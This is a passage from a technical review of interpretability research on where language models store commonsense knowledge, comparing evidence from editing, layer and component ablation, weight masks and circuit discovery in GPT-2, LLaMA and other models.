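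The best defence of editing is that how well an edit generalizes matters more than whether it works on one prompt. MEMIT's facts carried over to most paraphrases. The model's original layers turned the new MLP outputs into answers without being trained to do so, which would be surprising unless they normally obtained facts about a subject from the same position in a similar form. On this view, editing can't identify the particular weights that held the old fact, but it is good evidence that the model normally uses MLP outputs at the subject to recall facts.

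Interventions outside the MLP weights can also generalize. Cao and colleagues built a method that adjusts the attention outputs and the residual stream while the model runs, without changing any weights. On layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, it succeeded on 93% of paraphrases, compared with 80% for ROME. It relies on a separate detector to decide when to intervene, so it is a weaker test of the model's own retrieval. Still, it shows that intervening in places where the model may never have stored the old answer can produce a new one that generalizes well.

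The reply is also weaker for everyday knowledge, because the edits generalized less well. Part of the difference comes from the tests. The paraphrases in CounterFact keep the subject's exact name, whereas "Ground takes in oil" replaces every word of "Soil absorbs oil" except the last. Fact edits also generalize less well when the name changes. On a dataset about well-known entities, ROME's success rate in GPT-2 XL fell from 96% to 53% when Cao and colleagues referred to the subject by another name. Its success rate was 22% on one type of question that combined the new fact with a second one, and zero on another type.

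But this fragility matters more for commonsense knowledge, because a fact about the Eiffel Tower concerns one thing with a few names, while knowledge about trees should apply to oaks, pines and anything else without legs. A more informative experiment would edit a premise, such as whether soil is porous, without editing the statements about what soil absorbs. If the labels for those statements then changed in the right direction, the edit would have reached something the model uses to judge many events. So far, editing early MLP layers has been an effective way to change GPT-2's plausibility labels, but the poor results on synonyms and reasoning suggest that the edits mostly left the knowledge behind those labels unchanged.

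## What is lost when layers, attention or MLPs are removed

A successful edit shows that changing certain weights can change an answer, while removing a component tests whether the model needs it to give that answer. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) state that if a model answers a set of questions equally well without a layer, it doesn't need that layer's weights to store the knowledge behind the answers. If the model does worse without the layer, the knowledge wasn't necessarily stored there, since the layer may only have passed information on.

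### Zero ablation, mean ablation and layer pruning

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. For an MLP layer, this leaves h(l−1) + a(l) as the hidden state after layer l. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many texts. Layer pruning deletes both the attention and the MLP of layer l, so layer l+1 receives h(l−1) unchanged.

Suppose an MLP layer adds (5, 1) at "soil", (5, −1) at "glass", and (5, 0) on average. The second number distinguishes porous things from others, while the 5 is a constant that later layers have adapted to. Mean ablation replaces each output with (5, 0), which removes only the distinction. Zero ablation replaces it with (0, 0), which also removes the 5 and could disrupt later layers on any input, even when porosity is irrelevant. The pruning experiments below delete components, so they could cause the same disruption.

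Removing layer 16 of OLMo did so much damage in the tests by Hinostroza and colleagues probably because later layers could not work properly without its output. The tests included mathematics and programming as well as everyday knowledge, and one layer is unlikely to have stored the knowledge for all of them.

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If layers 5 and 9 both store that soil is porous, removing either does no harm, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither stores it. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can make another more or less important.

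Some researchers briefly fine-tune a model after pruning to try to repair its broken processing, which they call healing. When Hinostroza and colleagues healed LLaMA-3-8B after removing a quarter of its layers, it hardly mattered which layers they had removed, and even a random choice was competitive. However, the fine-tuning probably taught the tasks as well as repairing the damage. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy 100, the best healed models averaged 60.5, while the original model's accuracies work out at about 55. The results therefore don't rule out that a particular quarter of the layers holds essential knowledge.

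### Removing one layer at a time

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed each layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B in turn and tested the model on HellaSwag. Each HellaSwag question describes the start of a situation, and the model must pick the most natural of four continuations. Removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on one likelihood-based measure and up to 50 on another. Removing a middle or late layer barely changed accuracy, and in some cases raised it slightly. Song, Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of commonsense task relies heavily on early layers.

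This agrees with the early peaks in the plausibility traces by Gupta and colleagues, but the early layers may matter for reasons unrelated to commonsense knowledge. Song and colleagues also tested the same model on key-value retrieval, where it only has to look up the value for a given key in a list. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points. Everyday knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the early layers must do something more basic that both tasks need, such as turning tokens into representations that later layers can use. The loss on HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence that early layers store commonsense knowledge.

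A better test would supply the relevant knowledge in the prompt. This should make up for losing a layer that provides that knowledge, but help much less after losing a layer that does basic processing. Song and colleagues ran a similar test with OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that often also require everyday knowledge. Removing almost any layer hurt accuracy less when the prompt included supporting evidence, and the evidence helped most with middle and deeper layers. These layers may therefore contribute some knowledge that the HellaSwag results don't reveal. However, the evidence also made the questions easier, which could protect accuracy against any kind of damage to the model.

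### How the score changes the apparent damage

HellaSwag results usually come from likelihood scoring, which counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. In generation, the model writes the answer itself. Song and colleagues compared the two methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of mostly academic and professional knowledge, in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter much with likelihood scoring, but removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses with generation.

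An invented example shows how the same damage can produce both results. The model has to continue "Soil absorbs" with either "oil" or "fire".

| Next word | Probability in the full model | Probability without one late layer |
|---|---|---|
| oil | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| fire | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| soil | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Removing the layer cuts the probability of "oil" in "Soil absorbs oil" by more than 90%. Likelihood scoring still counts the model as correct, because it compares only "oil" with "fire" and "oil" remains more probable, so the layer looks irrelevant. But if the model writes its most probable word, it now produces "Soil absorbs soil", and the same layer looks essential.

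The difference grows with answer length because errors accumulate. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.99, it completes a 16-token answer without an error 85% of the time. If the removal lowers this probability to 0.95, the figure falls to 44%. This might also partly explain why Huang and colleagues found so many relevant layers for free-text inferences of about this length.

Song and colleagues argue that likelihood scoring greatly underestimates how fragile pruned models are. That is a good reason to prefer generation when deciding whether a pruned model is fit for use, but it is less clear that generation is better for locating knowledge. In the example, the damaged model still ranks "oil" above "fire", so the association survives in some form even though the model can't express it. Generation can also fail because the model repeats itself or doesn't follow the required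 format.

Their evidence for this contrast doesn't come from commonsense questions either. They scored HellaSwag only by likelihood, and their other generation results come from GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Removing certain single layers of Qwen3-8B, such as layer 23 or layer 35, lowered the GSM8K score by as much as 50 points or more, but solving these problems takes several steps of reasoning. Having LLaMA-3.1-8B write answers to everyday questions with deeper layers removed would show whether commonsense knowledge also depends on those layers when the model has to express it.

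### Removing only attention or only MLP layers

Removing whole layers can't separate the contributions of attention and MLPs. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, removed the two separately. They gave each attention or MLP layer an importance score of one minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after it, then deleted the lowest-scoring ones. Their tests included HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA (choosing between two ways of doing an everyday physical task) and WinoGrande (choosing which of two things a pronoun refers to). Guessing gives 25% on the first two and 50% on the last two.

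| Model and removed layers | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 layers), none | 83.2 | 82.0 | 78.5 | 62.5 |
| 8 attention | 82.3 | 81.3 | 78.8 | 62.2 |
| 8 MLP | 33.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-13B (40 layers), none | 82.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 | 55.1 |
| 16 attention | 81.9 | 79.5 | 76.2 | 48.2 |
| 8 MLP | 75.6 | 76.0 | 75.1 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-70B (80 layers), none | 87.1 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 68.5 |
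| 40 attention | 84.4 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 66.2 |
| 8 MLP | 84.9 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 68.7 |
| 32 MLP | 64.2 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 59.8 |

Mistral-7B did almost as well on all four tests with a quarter of its attention layers removed, but removing a quarter of its MLP layers brought its HellaSwag score close to chance. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues likewise found that removing a third of Llama-2-13B's attention layers lowered its average score on three benchmarks, including HellaSwag, by only 0.9%. These results are consistent with everyday knowledge being in the MLP layers, but they don't prove it.

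MLP layers have more weights than attention layers, so removing the same number of each is not an even comparison. In Llama-2-13B the ratio is the usual two to one, so 8 MLP layers have as many weights as 16 attention layers. Removing the 8 MLP layers still does more harm on the three commonsense tests than removing 16 attention layers, though the difference on WinoGrande is only about one point. In Llama-2-70B, whose attention heads share some of their matrices, an MLP layer has more than four times as many weights as an attention layer, so 8 MLP layers match about 37 attention layers. Removing them does slightly less harm than removing 40 attention layers, so MLP layers don't seem to be more important per weight in this model.

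The pattern of losses doesn't look like a loss of everyday knowledge either. After 8 of its MLP layers were removed, Mistral-7B kept only 15% of its advantage over guessing on HellaSwag, but 56% on PIQA and 58% on WinoGrande. If those layers had held the model's everyday knowledge, its PIQA score would probably have fallen further.

In Llama-2-13B, removing 16 attention layers lowered the MMLU score by 6.9 points and the HellaSwag score by 0.3, while removing 8 MLP layers lowered MMLU by 0.6 points and HellaSwag by 6.6. This difference is more likely to come from the format of the tests than from attention layers storing academic knowledge and MLP layers storing commonsense knowledge. That division would fit badly with the tracing results for encyclopedic facts. MMLU usually requires the model to connect a letter with one of the options listed in the prompt, a task well suited to attention.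 HellaSwag depends on the probability of whole continuations, so anything that disturbs ordinary word prediction affects the score.

A later version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reports that removing MLP layers severely impairs a model's ability to distinguish between tokens, which supports the view that removing them breaks processing. It also reports redundant attention layers in randomly initialized models. These models have learned nothing, so the redundancy must come partly from the architecture and can't by itself show where training puts knowledge.

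The selection method also limits the comparison because it relies on cosine similarity, which Hinostroza and colleagues found to be a poor guide to a layer's importance. Removing a better-chosen set of MLP layers might have done less damage. The method also tended to remove deeper attention layers first, so the remaining early ones could still combine "soil", "absorbs" and "oil", and later layers could read the result from the residual stream.

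Removal experiments show that many individual attention layers are dispensable for commonsense tests, but models still need some of them. Llama-3-8B scored 82.2% on HellaSwag when intact, 71.2% without 16 of its 32 attention layers, and 42.2% without 20. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports that removing all of GPT-2's attention layers severely damaged the model. Cutting only the direct connection from each attention layer to the MLP layer beside it did much less harm, because the MLP layers could still use what earlier attention layers had added.

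### Training models without some of their MLP layers

Leaving out MLP layers before training can avoid the problem of broken processing, because the rest of the model never comes to depend on them. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained models with 285 million to 1.2 billion parameters after removing the MLPs from some layers. They enlarged the remaining MLPs to keep the total number of parameters the same. One 12-layer model had MLPs only in layers 6, 7 and 8, each four times the normal width.

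Concentrating the MLPs in 10% or 30% of the layers usually made a model worse. Spreading them over the middle 70% worked at least as well as the standard design in most comparisons. In a 24-layer model, this meant removing the MLPs from the first four and last four layers. Relative to the standard model, accuracy rose by 1.12% on HellaSwag and by 3.80% on zsRE, a set of encyclopedic questions. Putting the MLPs in the first 70% of the layers instead lowered these scores by 1.14% and 0.54%.

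These gains are too small to show that the middle layers are the best place for commonsense knowledge. The standard 24-layer model scored 34.1% on HellaSwag, so a relative gain of 1.12% is less than half a percentage point. Random guessing scores 25% on this test. With longer training, the average advantage of the middle arrangement in the 1.2-billion-parameter model shrank to between 0.04% and 0.09%.

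Ikeda and colleagues also estimated the importance of each layer's MLP by dividing a model's loss in performance equally among the layers that had no MLP. Middle layers scored highest. But the layers at the very centre lacked an MLP only in models that had concentrated their MLPs in about half of the layers or fewer, and many of those models performed badly wherever the MLPs were. The estimate therefore partly reflects the harm of concentrating MLPs in fewer layers.

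A model can do without MLPs in its first layers if it is trained without them. Other layers can evidently do whatever the early MLPs normally do, at least in small models that contain little knowledge to begin with. Song and colleagues' finding that a trained LLaMA model needs its early layers therefore doesn't show that everyday knowledge has to be there.

### Removing part of a matrix

An earlier method, LASER (Layer-Selective Rank Reduction), removes part of a single weight matrix. Sharma, Ash and Misra, in *The Truth Is in There*, wrote a matrix W as a sum of simple components:

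W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component detects one direction v in its input and adds one direction u to its output, scaled by σ. LASER keeps the components with the largest σ and deletes the rest, sometimes 99% of the total.

The best single reduction raised GPT-J's accuracy on the CounterFact dataset from 13.1% to 24.0%. The gains came mostly from late MLP layers, from around layer 20. Reducing early MLP layers did harm, while attention matrices could be reduced heavily without much harm but with little gain. The recovered facts tended to be rare in the training data. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak components instead, the model often produced common words such as "the", or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as one language in place of another. They suggest that these components normally interfere with the right answer.

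Their datasets mostly test encyclopedic facts and reading comprehension rather than commonsense knowledge. Still, LASER shows that accuracy after a removal doesn't measure how much knowledge remains. GPT-J already had the knowledge to answer the additional questions, and deleting weights made it accessible.

### What the commonsense benchmarks measure

The number of layers a model seems to need for a commonsense benchmark depends on how experimenters choose which layers to remove. Pruning by cosine similarity had suggested that HellaSwag, as a reasoning task, requires nearly all of them. Hinostroza and colleagues instead removed layers one at a time, each time measuring again to find the layer whose removal least harmed accuracy on HellaSwag's training questions. LLaMA-3-8B still scored over 75% with 22% of its layers removed, compared with 78.9% when intact.

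The layers kept by this process do not necessarily contain commonsense knowledge. Choosing which quarter of the layers to remove by accuracy on HellaSwag gave a HellaSwag score of 71.5%, but choosing by accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, gave 73.6%. If HellaSwag depended on a distinctive set of layers, choosing by HellaSwag accuracy should have given the higher score. This may have happened because removing one layer at a time doesn't always find the best combination, but it also suggests that the two tests rely largely on the same layers.

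Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tested more directly which abilities a benchmark requires. They defined ten abilities, including commonsense and causal reasoning, and used a language model to generate 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every weight θ in the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they estimated its importance to an ability as

importance = |(rate of change of the error with θ) × θ|

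They then set the most important 1.024% of the MLP weights to zero and measured the share of the model's advantage over guessing that it lost on each benchmark:

impact = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy from guessing)

On CommonsenseQA, the weights for commonsense and causal reasoning had an impact of 0.026, tied for the lowest of the ten abilities. The weights for inductive reasoning, which the researchers tested with tasks such as continuing a sequence of letters, had the highest impact, at 0.064. On HellaSwag, all ten abilities had similar impacts, from 0.024 to 0.041.

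The results give reason to doubt that a drop on a commonsense benchmark reflects a loss of commonsense knowledge, but they don't show that CommonsenseQA hardly tests commonsense. The model answered 77.1% of its questions correctly and guessing gives 20%, so impacts of 0.026 and 0.064 correspond to losses of about 1.5 and 3.6 percentage points. The weights important for different abilities may also overlap, since all ten sets of questions require the model to read a multiple-choice question and pick an option. Removing the same number of MLP weights at random would show how much of each loss is specific to an ability.

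Kim and colleagues limited the removal to MLP weights because including other weights did far more damage. When they removed the top weights for recalling details from a passage, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.3% to 73.5% if they chose only from MLP weights, but to 10.2% if they chose from all weights. They attribute the larger drop to damaged attention weights. He and colleagues found that models can lose many whole attention layers, which is compatible with this result because they removed the layers that seemed least important, whereas Kim and colleagues removed the individual weights that seemed most important.

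## Sparse subnetworks and circuits for everyday relations

Kim and colleagues removed the weights that seemed most important for a broad ability such as commonsense reasoning. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) looked for the weights GPT-2 needs to express only a few dozen chosen triples, such as that a fruit can be eaten. Yao and colleagues instead deleted as many connections as they could while the model still gave the right answer. The Bayazit and Yao studies both cover everyday knowledge and search attention and MLP layers together.

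### Training a mask to suppress chosen triples

Bayazit and colleagues remove a weight by setting it to zero. GPT-2 has far too many weights to try every combination, so they give each weight an adjustable number l and remove the weight if σ(l), calculated with some random noise, is above 0.5. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves GPT-2's own weights alone. It minimizes

loss = λ₁ · L(suppress) + λ₂ · L(other triples) + λ₃ · L(text) + λ₄ · L(size)

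where the λs set the importance of each term, and

L(suppress) = KL(uniform ‖ remaining model)

L(other triples) and L(text) = KL(original model ‖ remaining model)

L(size) = average of σ(l) over all the weights

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. L(suppress) is therefore lowest when the remaining model gives every word the same probability on the target triples. If the vocabulary had only four words, and GPT-2 completed "A fruit can be" with "eaten" at a probability of 0.7 and each of the others at 0.1, L(suppress) would be 0.43. If removing some weights changed the probabilities to 0.4 for "eaten" and 0.2 for each of the others, it would fall to 0.05. The next two terms penalize any change in the model's predictions on other triples and on Wikipedia text, and the last term favours small masks.

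Aiming for a uniform distribution lowers the probability of every likely word, so it would also make "peeled" less likely after "A fruit can be". This suits knowledge with several right answers, but it means the mask doesn't isolate a single triple.

### Results for ConceptNet and WordNet

Bayazit and colleagues built three of the target sets from ConceptNet, starting from "fruit", "sun" or "swimming" and collecting 36 to 40 connected triples for each. The triples have one-token answers, such as "Champagne is a type of wine". Seven smaller sets came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and contain only category statements such as "A chart is a map". None of the sets tests encyclopedic facts.

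The main measure is perplexity, which is one divided by the typical probability of the right word. A perplexity of 400 means a typical probability of about 1 in 400. The table gives results for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The random masks removed the same share of each weight matrix as the learned ones.

| Target | Original perplexity | After the learned mask | After a random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
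| Fruit (ConceptNet) | 382 | 1,126 | 395 |
| Sun (ConceptNet) | 388 | 1,276 | 417 |
| Swimming (ConceptNet) | 518 | 795 | 538 |
| Average of seven WordNet sets | 162 | 753 | 187 |

The ConceptNet masks removed less than 1% of the eligible weights, yet they hurt performance on the target triples far more than random masks did. They affected other text less. Perplexity on other ConceptNet triples rose by 2.8 on average, compared with 14.6 for random masks, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 0.2, compared with 1.5.

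It is less clear how much knowledge the masks suppressed, because GPT-2 small hardly expressed these triples to begin with. Before any removal, the right answer to a ConceptNet target ranked about 291st on average among possible next tokens. For swimming, the mask lowered the typical probability of the right answer from 0.19% to 0.13%, a loss of about a third. For fruit and sun, the loss was about two thirds. These drops in already low probabilities may not tell us much about facts to which a model assigns high probability.

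The test on other triples could also miss some damage. To avoid contradictory training signals, Bayazit and colleagues excluded every triple that shared a subject or an object with any target. A mask could therefore damage all of the model's knowledge about fruit, or make words like "eaten" less likely in general, and still do well on this test. The Wikipedia text would penalize the second effect only to the extent that such words occur in it.

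Tests with new phrasings give some evidence that the effect is not purely superficial. When Bayazit and colleagues reworded three of the WordNet sets in 20 ways, the masks still raised perplexity, by 492 to 916. But the original model's perplexity on these less natural wordings was already about 3,231, so the proportional increase was much smaller than on the training wordings, where perplexity at least doubled.

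Masks that removed whole neurons were less selective than masks that removed individual weights. On ConceptNet, the neuron masks raised the perplexity of other triples by 72, about as much as removing random neurons did. The weight masks never removed all of a neuron's input or output weights. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each MLP neuron stores its own piece of everyday knowledge, and fit better with the view of Meng and colleagues that associations are spread across a whole matrix.

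### CommonsenseQA after removal

If a mask removes knowledge, the model should also do worse on questions that require it. Bayazit and colleagues matched 363 CommonsenseQA test questions to ConceptNet triples and trained a mask to suppress those triples in GPT-2 small. They then fine-tuned the remaining model on the CommonsenseQA training questions in three ways. The first trained only a new output component that picks an option, the second also trained small added matrices (LoRA), and the third trained all the weights. The table gives accuracy on the 363 questions, where guessing would score 20%.

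| What they trained | Intact model | Random mask | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output component only | 37.2 | 34.0 | 22.8 |
| LoRA | 48.7 | 46.9 | 44.7 |
| All weights | 42.8 | 45.2 | 39.2 |

When only the output component was trained, accuracy fell almost to chance. To check whether this drop was specific to the suppressed triples, Bayazit and colleagues split the questions in half and trained a mask for each half. The masks lowered accuracy by 15.1 and 9.9 points on the halves they were trained for, but by only 7.0 and 7.3 points on the other halves.

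With LoRA, the model scored only 2.2 points lower with the learned mask than with a random one, a difference of about eight questions. The training questions are unlikely to have taught the model most of the associations needed for the test, so much of the knowledge it used on the test probably remained outside the mask. The learned mask may mainly have blocked the model's usual way of reaching that knowledge. The model could also have learned shortcuts during fine-tuning that don't depend on the suppressed triples.

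### Attention weights and the missing lower layers

In GPT-2 small, the masks removed the largest share of weights from the attention layers, particularly in layers 7 and 12 and in a few individual heads. This doesn't support a simple division in which MLP layers hold the knowledge. Within attention, the masks removed a larger share of the value matrices, which determine what a head passes on, than of the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens it attends to.

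But density is the percentage of a component's weights that the mask removes, and MLP layers have about twice as many weights as attention layers. A mask that removed 1.5% of the attention weights and 1% of the MLP weights would still remove more MLP weights in total. Bayazit and colleagues measured this split only for three WordNet sets, so it may differ for the ConceptNet sets. A high density in the value matrices also doesn't show whether the removed weights stored associations or only passed information on.

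The masks also covered only the upper half of the layers (layers 7 to 12 in GPT-2 small). The peaks that Gupta and colleagues found for plausibility judgments were all in the lower half of their models, so the masking results can't confirm or refute the claim that early MLP layers matter for everyday knowledge.

Bayazit and colleagues left out the lower layers because earlier research suggested that these do basic linguistic processing. They tested this choice on four target sets:

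| Layers the mask could change | Rise in target perplexity | Rise on other triples |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 243 | 11.8 |
| Upper 6 | 870 | 0.4 |
| Upper 3 | 1,185 | 4.2 |

Including the lower layers made the masks worse at both tasks. This might be because lower layers contain general-purpose components that are hard to remove selectively, or just because the larger search makes training harder. It is more informative that a mask confined to the last three layers (10 to 12) suppressed the triples so well. Such a mask may be stopping the answer from reaching the output while earlier layers still supply the underlying association.

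### Deleting the edges of a model

Yao and colleagues criticize mask methods of this kind for covering only some layers and possibly overlooking the connections between components. Their own method treats the model as a graph. Its nodes are the input, every attention head, every MLP layer and the output, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its result through the residual stream. They delete an edge by replacing one node's contribution to another node's input with zero, while leaving its contributions to all other nodes intact. An edge's score is

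S = log p(answer, with the edge) − log p(answer, without the edge)

If S is below a threshold, such as 0.01, the edge stays deleted and the search moves on to the next one. The edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

For each relation, Yao and colleagues built a circuit from examples that the model answered correctly, then ran that circuit alone on other examples. Hit@10 is the share of examples for which the right answer is among the model's ten most likely tokens. These are the results for GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model:

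| Relation | Kind | Circuit, examples used to build it | Full model, test | Circuit, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and its category | commonsense | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Fruit and its inside colour | commonsense | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Occupation and place of work | commonsense | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Country and capital | encyclopedic | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Landmark and country | encyclopedic | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
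| Country and language | encyclopedic | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person and native language | encyclopedic | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Adjective and antonym | linguistic | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Word and first letter | linguistic | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Word and last letter | linguistic | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Name and religion | stereotype | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Occupation and age | stereotype | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
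| Occupation and gender | stereotype | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Name and birthplace | stereotype | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

Random circuits of the same size scored zero on every relation. Commonsense is the only kind of relation on which the circuits did worse on average than the full model, at 0.25 against 0.56. On encyclopedic facts, the circuits averaged 0.47, against 0.21 for the full model. These averages alone don't establish that everyday knowledge is more spread out and so harder to capture in a small circuit.

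That conclusion would rest almost entirely on the colour of fruit. Without that relation, the commonsense averages are 0.31 and 0.37. The dataset has only 36 fruits, split between building the circuit and testing it, so one fruit changes the test score by at least five points. The circuit also did badly on the fruits used to build it, which suggests that the search failed. This can happen when small losses accumulate. If deleting each of 300 edges lowers the log probability by 0.009, every loss is below a threshold of 0.01, but together the deletions make the answer about 15 times less likely.

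A circuit that ranked all six possible inside colours above every other word would score 1.00 without any information about individual fruits. The actual fruit circuit scored 0.13, so it had evidently lost even the general tendency to answer with a colour. The circuit for object categories, one of the smallest in the study at 102 edges, kept most of the full model's performance, so everyday relations don't always need large circuits. The result for places of work is inconclusive because the full model itself scored only 0.10.

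The gains for facts also need caution. Yao and colleagues suggest that the other components add noise that hinders the full model, much as Sharma and colleagues suggested for the weight components they deleted. But a circuit that always promoted ten common languages would also score well on countries and their languages, and a comparison with random circuits can't rule this out. The full model's test scores of 0.00 for capitals and 0.10 for places of work are also puzzling, because Yao and colleagues report in a separate count that GPT-2 Medium had the right answer in its top ten for all 24 capitals and for 28 of 38 places of work. Different prompts could explain the gap, but then some of the circuits' gains may come from an unusually poor baseline.

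### Mover heads, relation heads and MLP layers

Yao and colleagues examined the circuits by converting each node's output into a ranking of tokens. They found two recurring kinds of attention head, and some heads act as both. A mover head attends from the last position to the subject and brings back information. A relation head attends to the words that express the relation and adds tokens associated with it.

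The main example is an encyclopedic fact, "The official language of France is French". In GPT-2 Medium, a relation head in layer 14 attends to the relation and outputs tokens such as "language". A mover head in the same layer attends to "France". Both feed into the MLP in layer 17, after which "French" is the top token at the last position. Later heads raise its probability. Deleting a mover head made other languages, such as Italian and Spanish, more likely, while deleting a relation head made words like "a" and "that" more likely. The relation head therefore seems to narrow the answer to a language, and the mover head seems to narrow it to the language of France.

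Yao and colleagues found "French" already present in the mover head's output, while the word "France" had almost no probability at the last position. This is evidence against a division of labour in which attention delivers "France" and the MLP turns it into "French". The circuit doesn't show whether the head extracted an answer that earlier layers had added at "France" or helped to produce the answer with its own weights.

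They describe no comparable example for everyday knowledge, but they list important heads for places of work in layers 13, 14 and 19 of GPT-2 Medium and in layers 18, 28 and 30 of the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. If these heads work in the same way, one might move information about "nurse" to the end of the sentence while another signals that the answer should be a place. But a nurse can work in a hospital, a school or a private home, so the heads would have to promote several answers at once.

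Direct evidence about everyday relations comes from prompts that begin with solved examples, which brought new attention heads into the circuit. For the relation between a substance and its phase of matter, removing these heads lowered the model's score from 78.7 to 52.9, while removing randomly chosen heads lowered it to 71.2. However, the new heads attend mainly to the examples in the prompt, so they probably help the model recognize the task rather than store knowledge about substances.

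The graph also divides attention layers more finely than MLP layers. In each layer of GPT-2 Medium, the 16 attention heads are separate nodes, but the whole MLP is a single node. Deleting an edge from an MLP removes the contribution of thousands of neurons to a later node, whereas deleting an edge from a head removes much less. The number of heads and MLPs in a circuit is therefore a poor measure of their relative importance. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that capturing what the MLPs do would require looking at individual neurons.

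### Why different subnetworks can pass the same test

*Query Circuits* (2025) describes two standard tests. Running a circuit alone tests whether it is sufficient, and running the model without it tests whether it is necessary. The Hit@10 scores above come from the sufficiency test and the perplexity results of Bayazit and colleagues come from the necessity test, so neither result implies the other.

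A small part of the network can produce an answer without being the part that the full model relies on specifically for that answer. Bayazit and colleagues showed this by training a mask to find weights that could express the target triples on their own. Removing those weights raised perplexity by 154 on the target triples and by 84 on unrelated ones, so the weights were not specific to the targets.

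Several different sets of weights can also each be necessary for the same answer. In the earlier example about soil and oil, removing any one of three components destroys the answer, so three masks with no weights in common could all count as critical. Bayazit and colleagues got different masks when they ran their search three times on the same WordNet set with different random seeds. Only about 3.7% of the weights removed in at least one run were removed in all three.

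That is far more than the roughly 0.005% expected from three unrelated random selections of this size. But masks for three different WordNet sets overlapped by 3.6%, which is almost the same. The shared weights therefore seem to be useful for suppressing any triple, and there is no sign of a common store for a particular set. Removing only the weights shared by all three seeds had little effect on the target triples, while removing every weight found in any run raised target perplexity about five times as much as a single mask did. Each mask evidently left some of the knowledge, or some routes to it, intact.

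Sufficient circuits vary for a different reason, which is that different sets of heads can each produce the right answer. Suppose the right answer needs 3 points to outscore the other answers, and four heads contribute 2 points each. Any two heads are enough, so the first two and the last two form separate circuits that both work. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a large network must contain many nearly separate circuits of this kind.

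They also tested the search procedure that Yao and colleagues used, this time on sentences in which GPT-2 has to choose the right name from two. Changing only the order in which the search visited the heads within each layer produced very different circuits. With deleted edges set to zero, the circuits averaged about 2,195 edges and 87.5% accuracy, but of the 6,951 edges that occurred in at least one circuit, only 302 occurred in all of them. This task requires no stored everyday knowledge, but the results still give good reason to expect that another search order would produce a different circuit for the colour of fruit, perhaps a much better one.

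Setting a component to zero can also make it seem to store a particular fact when it only carries a general signal. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 MLP neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to matter for questions about capitals. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But giving them the values they had on other capital questions also did almost nothing, so they carried no detectable information about any particular capital. Yao and colleagues' circuits have no safeguard against this problem. Bayazit and colleagues' masks are less open to it, since a mask that removed such a general signal would also have harmed the other triples.

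A circuit's measured size depends on how much of the model's performance it must preserve. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-2 Large and three newer models ConceptNet relations about concepts with invented names. They kept enough edges to preserve 70% of the model's performance on each concept, because preserving 90% or more often required circuits too large to interpret. Circuits for concepts with similar properties overlapped more than circuits for unrelated ones, so circuits can reflect the content of everyday knowledge. But similar concepts also tend to have similar answers, so part of the overlap may come from producing the same words.

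Which components matter also depends on how the question is asked. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, extended the mask method to attention heads and MLP neurons in OLMo-2 and Gemma-2, using encyclopedic facts. For the same fact, they found almost entirely different components for open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In one typical experiment, removing the components for one format lowered accuracy on that format by 29% to 89%, but by no more than 8% on the others. If everyday knowledge works the same way, the components needed to label "Soil absorbs oil" as true may differ from those needed to complete "Soil absorbs".

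In Gemma-2-9B, the masks that Elhelo and colleagues trained selected MLP neurons and no attention heads. This appears to be strong support for the MLP account, at least for facts, but the training loss could have led the search to leave out heads that contribute. The loss penalizes the share of heads and the share of neurons separately, and there are roughly a hundred times as many neurons, so selecting one head adds as much to the loss as selecting about a hundred neurons.

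## Attention heads in everyday reasoning

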